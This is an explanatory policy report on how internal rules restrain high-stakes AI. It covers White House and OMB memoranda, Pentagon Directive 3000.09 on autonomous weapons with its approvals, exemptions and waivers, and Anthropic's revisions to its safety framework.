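# Internal policy as a restraint on high-stakes AI: agency directives, review boards and company safety frameworks

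## What is internal policy, and how does it differ from a law or a treaty?

Internal policy is a rule that an organisation sets for its own conduct and can change without the consent of a legislature or another state. In the United States, much of what limits the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, intelligence work and public services is internal policy. So are the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an order that its deputy secretary signed, and the rules for AI in civilian agencies come from the White House budget office. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its own conditions for releasing them.

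Internal policy differs from law most clearly in how it can be repealed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a set of orders on AI in defence and intelligence. It "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSM-25 had emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The president could make the change without a vote in Congress. To repeal a statute, Congress would have had to pass a bill and then get his signature or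 override his veto. A treaty is a promise between states, so a government may be able to withdraw from it but cannot rewrite it alone.

A company can change its internal policy as quickly as a president can. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy without needing a regulator's permission. The new version no longer committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

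A rule restrains an organisation to the extent that the organisation acts differently than it would have without the rule. A strict rule restrains nothing if the organisation would have behaved the same way anyway. How much a rule restrains is also separate from how easily it can be revoked, and a rule that one official could revoke tomorrow may still restrain a good deal while it is in force.

### The instruments

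The presidential memorandum sits at the top of the American system of internal policy. Presidents have issued directives of some kind since 1789, according to *Presidential Directives* (2019), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, although the Constitution does not explicitly mention the power. The names of these directives vary between administrations but matter little. Justice Department lawyers concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. Officials throughout the executive branch must obey it, and it stays in force under the next president until that president acts. Congress can revoke a directive by law or refuse to fund it if the president's authority came from a statute, but the separation of powers may prevent this if the authority came from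 the president's own constitutional powers.

A department head sets policy by directive, a standing written order that assigns duties within the department. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, sets rules for its directives in the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). The secretary or deputy secretary signs nearly all directives, and most may not exceed twelve pages or contain procedures. Instructions rank one step lower. Senior officials such as the under secretaries sign them, each within their own field, and they can include general procedures. Directives and instructions both bind the whole department, from the military services to the combatant commands.

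The department can change a directive or an instruction through internal paperwork. Once a draft exists, the department's timetable allows 160 working days to issue a new document, 98 to make a substantive change and 51 to cancel one. Officials can move faster when the president or the secretary makes something a priority, and the secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside this process. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the secretary 90 calendar days to update Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending in late July 2026, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

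The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, writes for the whole executive branch, so its memoranda are roughly equal in rank to department directives. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the current memorandum on AI, M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and is addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including the independent regulators. A later director can rewrite M-25-21 in the same way. Having no memorandum at all would be harder to defend, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue one.

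A review board's charter has a narrower scope. The under secretary of defense for policy approves the charter of the working group that advises on autonomous weapons, and can presumably replace it later. The charter governs the group's own work, while more senior officials make the decision on a weapon. In the civilian agencies, M-25-21 requires each large agency to have an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or someone of equal rank, though an existing committee can serve as the board.

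A company safety framework, which stands outside this hierarchy, is an AI company's published policy for judging and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The company issues the framework and can change it, and only its own staff must obey it. Under Anthropic's original arrangement, the board had to approve any change after consulting a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

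### Six tests

Six questions help in judging any of these rules, and they apply equally well to a statute or a treaty.

- Coverage: what falls outside the rule? M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system.
- Discretion: who may lift the rule in a case that it covers? The deputy secretary of defense can waive the top-level review of an autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need".
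- Independence: do the reviewers answer to the people whose project they are reviewing? The under secretary who approves the weapons working group's charter also assigns its chair, and is one of the three officials who approve the weapon.
- Visibility: what can outsiders see? Many presidential directives on national security stay secret for years or decades.
- Durability: what does it take to change the rule? For NSM-25 it took one sentence and a signature.
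- Consequences: what happens after a breach? A civilian agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that falls short of the minimum safeguards, but M-25-21 gives members of the public no right to enforce this.

"High-impact" in that last example is a technical term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

An exemption limits a rule's coverage, so nobody has to decide anything in an exempt case and there may be no record. A waiver is an official's decision to lift the rule in a case it does cover, and that decision can leave a record. Under AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an archive copy of the OMB memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard only after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within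 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid, and may not delegate this responsibility. The agency must also publish a summary, where law and government policy allow. The exemption for national security systems carries none of these duties. For those systems, Vought pointed agencies to other guidelines and policies, mostly internal ones, including Directive 3000.09 and the intelligence community's ethics principles.

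Reviewers' independence also varies. M-25-21 requires someone who had no part in developing a high-impact system to review its impact assessment before an official accepts the risk, but the reviewer works for the same agency. This review should catch careless work, but it is much less certain that it would stop a project the agency's leaders badly want.

Outsiders can make an internal policy more visible without controlling it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes how Congress has done this with Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. The Pentagon can still rewrite the directive. Congress could also codify it by writing its substance into statute, and then no administration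 could undo it alone.

### The case for and against self-imposed rules

The best argument for internal policy starts with the organisation's own knowledge. The Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons includes weapons testers, lawyers, AI specialists and planners from the Joint Staff, and few legislatures could assemble a similar group. Its members can also discuss facts that a public statute could not mention. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and the Pentagon keeps a separate website for its classified rules.

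Knowledge of this kind allows internal policies to be detailed. Directive 3000.09 provides for further testing when a software change gives a weapon a new operating state, and M-25-21 lists what an impact assessment must contain, including the signature of the person who accepts the risk. A legislature could write rules this detailed, but it probably would not, and they would become outdated. Organisations can revise their own rules far more often. Trump told agencies to review their national security AI guidance every year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

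Another argument concerns honesty. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. They also expect today's safety frameworks to become outdated as models improve, and see a willingness to revise them as a virtue.

One objection to internal policy is that the organisation that writes the rule also decides when it applies and whether anyone has broken it, and can change the rule when it becomes a burden. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but by February 2026 the company had dropped that language. Its main reason was that a company that slowed down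 alone would fall behind, and less responsible developers might take the lead.

That reason may well be sound, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. But a company can give the same reason whenever a commitment becomes burdensome, as any commitment that restrains it probably will. Although they were sympathetic to the change overall, Williams and Freund thought it made the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. They also wrote that the reports Anthropic offered in place of the pause still leave the company "grading its own homework".

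The burden of complying with a policy can also affect how an organisation applies it, even when the text hasn't changed. Anthropic made this point about its own earlier policy, which set capability thresholds, or levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold could mean great expense or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Government rules have the same weakness, because the organisation that first decides whether stricter requirements apply is the one that would have to meet them. Officials inside an agency decide whether its AI counts as high-impact, and some autonomous weapons skip top-level review once the department has documented that they fall within an exception.

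Speed also has a drawback, because an internal rule can be withdrawn quickly. On the Pentagon's timetable, cancelling a directive takes about a third as long as issuing one. The consequences of being seen to retreat can slow an organisation down. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment had some force because deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly a regulator's attention. If so, an internal rule should hold better when outsiders can see it change and someone can impose consequences for the change, which leaves a secret rule with little protection of this kind.

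One would expect the three kinds of rule to compare roughly as follows, before looking at how any of them has worked in practice.

| Test | Internal policy | Statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The organisation draws the line and may leave out its most sensitive work | The legislature draws the line, perhaps with exemptions for defence and intelligence | Only states that join |
| Discretion | Senior insiders grant waivers | Officials grant waivers where the text allows | Each state largely interprets its own duties |
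| Independence | Reviewers usually work for the organisation | Courts and legislative committees can review | Other states watch, sometimes with inspectors |
| Visibility | Mostly the organisation's choice | Public text; reports where the law demands them | Public text; conduct may be hard to verify |
| Durability | Lasts until the rule-maker or a successor changes it | Lasts until the legislature amends or repeals it | Lasts until the parties amend it or a state leaves |
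| Consequences | Discipline, embarrassment or nothing | Lawsuits, penalties or loss of funds | Protest or retaliation, seldom a court |

Of the three, treaties are the most speculative restraint on AI weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional arms, but that forum decides by consensus, and a text that every military power can accept may place few limits on them.

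Internal policy can survive a change of government even though it is easy to revoke. When OMB replaced its Biden-era memorandum in 2025, it merged two categories of risky AI into one but kept many of the procedures. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists pre-deployment testing, impact assessments, continuous monitoring and the waiver process among the parts that survived. NSM-25 fared worse under the same president. EPIC found that its replacement gave agencies little information on how to protect the rights it mentions. A signature was enough to remove either document, so ease of revocation alone cannot explain why so much of the OMB memorandum survived.

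## How does the Pentagon approve an autonomous weapon?

Every new American weapon goes through testing, a legal review and a procurement decision. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The Department of Defense issued the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. Trump ordered an update that was due in early September 2026, but no new text had appeared by early December.

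### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ..." One example is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. It circles over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radar emissions that match its onboard library, then homes in on the source and attacks. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen used the Harpy to show that the definition does not depend on machine learning. Ordinary software is enough to make a weapon autonomous in this sense, and a missile that uses AI only to steer does not qualify.

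Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended ships since 1980, works this way when a crew switches it to automatic because more missiles are coming in than a person can track.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses the target, but the weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide itself in. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on.

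An operator can choose a group of targets as well as a single target, but before 2023 it was unclear how large or loosely defined that group could be. The current directive limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and rules out a general class, such as every tank of one model. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, reviewed its replacement line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He called this limit the most significant clarification in the new directive because it bears directly on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

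### What "human judgment" requires

The directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon or set a general rule that a person must approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A 2018 government white paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

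Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, gives an example of how little control its requirement for human judgment can involve. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), he imagines a future air-to-air missile in a battle where communications are down. A commander has authorised force and a pilot launches the missile, which then uses computer vision to look for a target and cannot be recalled. Horowitz counts the authorisation and the launch as human judgment, as he does with today's radar-guided missiles.

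Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is. Flexibility is defensible, since a gun defending a ship at sea and a drone hunting vehicles near a town pose very different risks. But on Horowitz's reading, almost any weapon that a commander knowingly sends on a mission involves some human judgment, so the phrase alone would rarely give a reviewer grounds to reject a weapon.

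The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intend, or else break off or ask for further input. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum for either.

Officials have often described the rule as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. Allen pointed out that no such policy existed, and that the directive expressly exempted from senior review the kind of defence Pelini was working on. A Defense Department official repeated the mistake in June 2026, telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under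 the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase appears nowhere in the text, and Horowitz says that his office left it out on purpose. (The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did promise a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons.) Horowitz also thinks that the misreadings discourage the services from developing autonomous weapons, which would mean that some of the directive's restraint comes from a requirement it doesn't contain.

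### The two approvals

The military service or agency that wants an autonomous weapon sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. That official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is different for each approval because research and procurement have had separate under secretaries since 2018.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
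|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the way the service plans to use the weapon | The service has demonstrated it with the actual controls, tactics and training |
| Control of attacks | Attacks stay within the intended time and area; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
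| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in data, surroundings or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that staff can reprogram it quickly |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
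| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Officials must verify seven items at each stage, fourteen in all, compared with eleven under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Allen called the older process "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz described the current one as a simple checklist based on rules that already exist. Most of the items are standards that any weapon should meet, as Horowitz says, but Allen was also referring to how hard it is to get three senior officials to sign. The standard for failures is also moderate, since to "minimize" them means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

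The AI ethics items refer to five principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and they can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
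- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

Before 2023 it was unclear how these principles related to the directive. Both approvals now include them, but only for weapons that contain AI, so a conventionally programmed weapon like the Harpy would presumably not have to meet them. Some of the principles are much easier to check than others. A tester can check whether an operator can shut a weapon down, but it is less obvious what equity requires of software that recognises tanks. The directive leaves officials to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

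Developers have a good deal of freedom early on, because the first approval is needed only before formal development. That stage begins at a procurement decision called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for the rest. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit earlier research, prototyping and experiments. But a service cannot avoid approval for combat use by calling a weapon a prototype, because fielding includes any operational use, whatever the procurement route.

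A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Allen had asked in 2022 whether a service would have to repeat the review each time it retrained a machine learning model, which could make an already difficult process impossible. The new wording suggests that routine retraining would not require another review, but it doesn't define "substantially".

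### The working group and the testers

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, new in 2023, advises the senior officials. A service can also ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. Scharre says that under the old directive it was unclear even where to take that question. Every member must be a federal employee or on active duty, so outside experts cannot join.

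Some people thought this help would speed weapons through approval. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association said the revision let project managers proceed with a clear idea of the criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said in the same article that it was "not a policy of self-restraint". That is a fair description of the text, which sets out how to get a weapon approved and doesn't prohibit any type of weapon.

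Testing covers many more weapons than senior review does. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic trials, including a search for unexpected behaviour and attempts to hack them. Testers must also confirm that staff can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. These rules apply whichever procurement route a service uses. The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's realistic trials, approves the test plans for major programmes and sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for further tests.

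### Exemptions and the waiver

Several kinds of technology lie outside the directive altogether:

- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and those that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or a wire
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

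Other weapons must meet the directive's design and testing rules but do not need senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are one such group. Another consists of weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming. ("Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, as opposed to people.)

Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, are also exempt if they fire only at materiel and are responding to a sudden or overwhelming attack. In 2012 this exemption covered a weapon only if it was on the base or vessel it defended. It now also covers networked weapons located elsewhere, so nobody may be beside the weapon to switch it off if it malfunctions.

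The last exemption, for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, was new in 2023 and is the loosest. Scharre noted that it lacks the condition about sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with a cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them, and the service would not have needed senior approval for the cannon. He said nearly any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone.

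The deputy secretary can waive a required senior review for urgent military need if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries asks. The text does not define urgency, give the waiver an end date or require officials to do the review later. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process entirely. He also noticed that the list of officials who may ask for a waiver now has "or" where it used to have "and", so in theory one of them can ask without the others' agreement.

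The 2012 version did not allow the deputy secretary to waive the legal review, but the current version drops that exception. The change has a limited effect because a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the requirement for senior officials to check that this review took place, but not the review itself or the testing rules.

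### A worked example

Suppose the Army is buying a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. A soldier watching its video feed picks out a truck, and the drone tracks the truck and steers itself into it. The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. This drone does not need it, as the first question establishes, because the Army intends it only for semi-autonomous use. The Army records that decision, and the drone continues through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement.

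The Army then wants to add a second mode. A soldier will draw a square on a map, and the drone will search it for mobile missile launchers and attack the first one it recognises. The soldier has chosen only a general class of target, which does not count as selecting a target under the directive. The drone is now an autonomous weapon system, even though the old mode still works, and it has no earlier senior approval to rely on. The next three questions on the chart concern the exemptions for autonomous weapons. None applies, because the drone is attacking rather than defending a base or a vehicle, crewed or uncrewed, and it carries explosives.

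So the Army needs approval before it formally develops the new mode. The square on the map and the drone's limited flying time help to show that attacks will stay within a set area and time. The harder questions would probably be whether the drone could mistake a non-target, such as a civilian lorry with a similar outline, for a launcher, and what it does if it finds no launcher. If the officials approve, the Army can build and test the mode, but it must return with the results before any unit uses it in combat. If they refuse, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system. If the Army later added tanks to the target list, it would probably need two more approvals, because the intended targets would have changed.

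Suppose the manufacturer has already built the second mode into every drone, and the Army orders its soldiers never to use it. The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but it also fits the definition of a semi-autonomous one because the Army intends it to attack only what a soldier has chosen. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so on a literal reading this drone would not need senior review. Scharre takes this clause to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. His reading is safer, but the Army could cite the word "intended" against it.

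The Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril, is a real weapon that comes close to this case. According to Just Security, it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether it attacks. The drone therefore seems to operate as a semi-autonomous weapon because of how people have chosen to configure and use it.

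The directive requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The current version has no equivalent rule, only a general requirement that weapons stay within what the commander and operator intend. For the Army's drone, the main barrier between the two modes could be an order to the soldiers who use it.

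A weapon's status can become unclear during a mission. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones on its way to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose the formation, but it is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it.

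### Is targeting software a weapon?

Much of the military's use of AI comes before a weapon is used, when staff are deciding what to attack. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in 2026. The directive covers only weapon systems, and it takes its definition of that term from a separate Pentagon dictionary. Target-ranking software is clearly part of a weapon when it is built into a drone, but the same software is probably outside the directive when it runs at a headquarters and sends recommendations to officers.

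In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should count any software agent that can select and engage targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon system, whether it sits inside a munition or commands one. They point out that the existing test depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is selecting and engaging as the directive uses those terms, they argue, and it will soon do so without an operator. They also cite the White House memorandum that ordered the update, because it requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. They want the military to adopt this kind of software faster, under rules that fit it.

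Just Security's more modest proposal would keep the current categories and ask the Pentagon to explain how they apply to newer systems, including AI agents that plan and carry out a series of steps. It does not specify which category such agents belong in, but it warns that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems, which would make any policy that reviews one weapon at a time harder to apply.

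Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the defense secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons "or targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026). He thus treated targeting software as separate from weapons. Under that approach, the Pentagon could set rules for the software without calling it a weapon.

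Bondar and Mande argue persuasively that the directive should cover software that chooses a target and orders a strike by itself. If a drone needs senior review to do that, it is hard to see why a program commanding a hundred drones should not. They go too far in adding that the directive should cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, since that could include software that schedules fuel deliveries.

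The proposed change would also do less than it seems to for software that only recommends targets. Even if the Pentagon called such software a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous as long as an officer made the final choice, so it would not need senior review. It would have to meet the directive's rules on testing, legal review and clear controls, which would be a real gain. But the directive requires only an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and sets no minimum for how long the officer must spend on each recommendation or how much the officer must know about the target.

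## Has the Pentagon's weapons review restrained anything?

Pentagon officials do not appear to have publicly named any weapon that went through senior review, so outsiders cannot say whether the review has ever stopped one. The review may still have changed what the services built, but the evidence for that is indirect, and some of it comes from a former official who thought the directive restrained the military too much.

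### The public record

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". A likely reason is that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service wrote in a 2022 edition of its primer, quoted by Human Rights Watch. The spokesperson's statement does not rule out that a service altered or abandoned projects before it had to apply for review.

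After the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, officials stopped giving even this much detail. Five days later, one of them told advocacy groups at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons. The trade publication DefenseScoop then spent months asking whether the department had approved any autonomous weapon, and described the replies in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In August a senior official said "We have started that process" but suggested that the details were classified. He might have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new procedure was running. In September a spokesperson said that the department could not discuss the review of "any particular weapon system".

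The spokespeople did not explain the silence. The department's 2019 statement showed that it could publish yearly totals without describing any weapon, so it could still keep designs secret, which is easy to justify. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews in June 2026. The defence committees in Congress may know more, since the Pentagon must report to them on approvals and waivers.

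There may have been few weapons to review. The Congressional Research Service has written that the United States is not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. Breaking Defense reported in February 2023 that even the most advanced programmes were still experiments, which the directive does not cover. Its examples were the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones.

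### Why zero refusals proves little

Even if the Pentagon announced that it had never refused a weapon, that would be little evidence of how much the review restrains the services. A refusal wastes the time and money a service has already spent on a design, so a sensible project manager would find out beforehand what senior officials were likely to accept, then redesign the weapon, make it fit an exemption or give up. None of these choices leads to a refusal. There would also be no refusals if the officials approved everything, or if the services only ever wanted weapons that met the criteria.

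In an invented example, the services have ten ideas for weapons that would find and attack targets without an operator. Two teams decide to let an operator choose the targets, purely to avoid senior review. A third team drops its idea because it could not show that the weapon would stay within a set area. Two more teams shorten their weapon's flying time to satisfy the reviewers, then apply. The other five apply with their original designs. Officials approve all seven applications, a 100% approval rate, even though the rule has changed or stopped five of the ten ideas.

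Now suppose the services have ten different ideas and the rule changes none of them. Two of the weapons would have had an operator choosing the targets anyway, because the software could not choose them well enough. The services drop a third because its engine costs too much. The other seven teams apply with their original designs, and the officials again approve them all. Anyone who saw only the applications and decisions could not distinguish the two cases.

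To tell them apart, an investigator would need records from before the applications:

- the first design for each weapon, from before its team had spoken to the working group, to compare with what the service eventually built
- the questions that teams put to the working group, and the advice they got
- the decisions that a weapon was exempt, with the reasons
- a list of abandoned projects, with reasons written down at the time.

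Some of this paperwork should already exist, because the department has to document some of its decisions that a weapon is exempt. But even complete records might not show why a design changed. Horowitz says that the Collaborative Combat Aircraft's designers, for example, gave it autonomy in many tasks, including flight, but left a human pilot overseeing the use of force. He does not say whether the Air Force did this because of the directive, because the technology was not ready, or because its pilots and commanders preferred it.

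A change in the rule, such as the 2023 exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, would offer a better test. The old requirement was probably holding the services back if they had wanted such weapons for years but proposed them only after the change, and probably wasn't if proposals continued at the same rate. Better software or the war in Ukraine could also have increased demand after 2023, so an investigator would need to compare these proposals with those for weapons whose review requirements stayed the same.

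A redesign may also do little to increase human control. If a team left the autonomous mode in place and only told soldiers not to use it, that would count as a change in the example above, but a commander could easily reverse it during a war.

### A comparison with pathogen research

The US health department had a similar review for experiments that could make dangerous pathogens more dangerous. Under a framework it adopted in December 2017, which the government has since replaced, a departmental panel had to consider certain proposals before the department funded them. Only about three projects reached the panel in the framework's first five years. They included experiments on how bird flu could become more transmissible between mammals, which the panel allowed.

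So few projects reached the panel mainly because the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health, first judged whether a proposal needed the panel's review. The framework covered only work that officials could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic. It excluded some work on vaccines and on monitoring natural outbreaks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in January 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The funding agency's staff therefore had wide discretion to decide that a project fell outside the framework.

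The Pentagon's process has the same weakness, because most of the sorting happens before a weapon reaches the senior officials. A small caseload could therefore mean that the rule is strict and scientists or weapons designers avoid work that would trigger it, or that the rule is loose and rarely applies. Outsiders knew roughly how many projects had reached the health panel, so they could ask whether the number was too low. The public has had no equivalent figure for weapons since 2019.

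### What officials and critics say

Horowitz called the working group a "clearing house" in 2023 and told DefenseScoop that "lots of conversations" were always going on about different systems. If the directive has improved any weapons, it probably did so through these conversations, since a designer can still change a weapon cheaply at that stage. Another official told DefenseScoop that the department was putting the new version's rigour into practice. Neither official gave an example of a weapon that had changed, nor does Horowitz's long 2025 article on the directive.

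His article offers better evidence of a different effect, which is that the directive discouraged people who misread it. He writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Some of them may therefore never have proposed weapons that could have been approved, which would also help to explain why no weapon had needed review by 2019. But Horowitz wanted the military to adopt more autonomy, so he had a reason to stress this effect, and he did not identify any programme that it stopped.

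He makes a much weaker case that the review itself restrains anyone, and he does not seem to want to make a strong one. If the checklist only restates existing rules, as he says, and the services would have followed those rules anyway, the review makes no difference to the weapons they field. Its defenders cannot easily claim both that it adds almost nothing and that it is an important safeguard.

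The review could still matter because it makes senior people pay attention. Horowitz says the directive reminds leaders to take "an extra look" at weapons that might otherwise cause concern. Senior officials who have to sign an approval may ask harder questions than lower-ranking officials would under the same rules. Horowitz adds that troops may trust a weapon more if it has passed the review, and so use it more effectively. That is a benefit if the weapon is good, but it means the review can encourage the use of autonomous weapons as well as restrain it.

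Human Rights Watch wants transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. It also rightly asks for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review at all. Its more basic objection is that the process can approve weapons that target people. The directive tolerates some failures so that weapons can still engage targets. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging targets may be the right standard for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and it wants both banned.

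People who oppose a ban can still accept the complaint about secrecy. The Pentagon holds most of the records that would show whether the review works and has chosen not to publish even a summary. It can hardly expect outsiders to credit it for changes it won't describe. The secrecy doesn't show that the review is ineffective, though, and Human Rights Watch itself grants that several of the directive's requirements could help to keep humans involved "if properly applied".

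### Fewer testers

The senior officials do not test weapons. They rely on evidence from the services, and on the Pentagon's operational test office to judge whether the tests were realistic. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. In a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees cited a GAO finding that the test office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The group covering land warfare had gone from 19 posts to 4, then back to 5.

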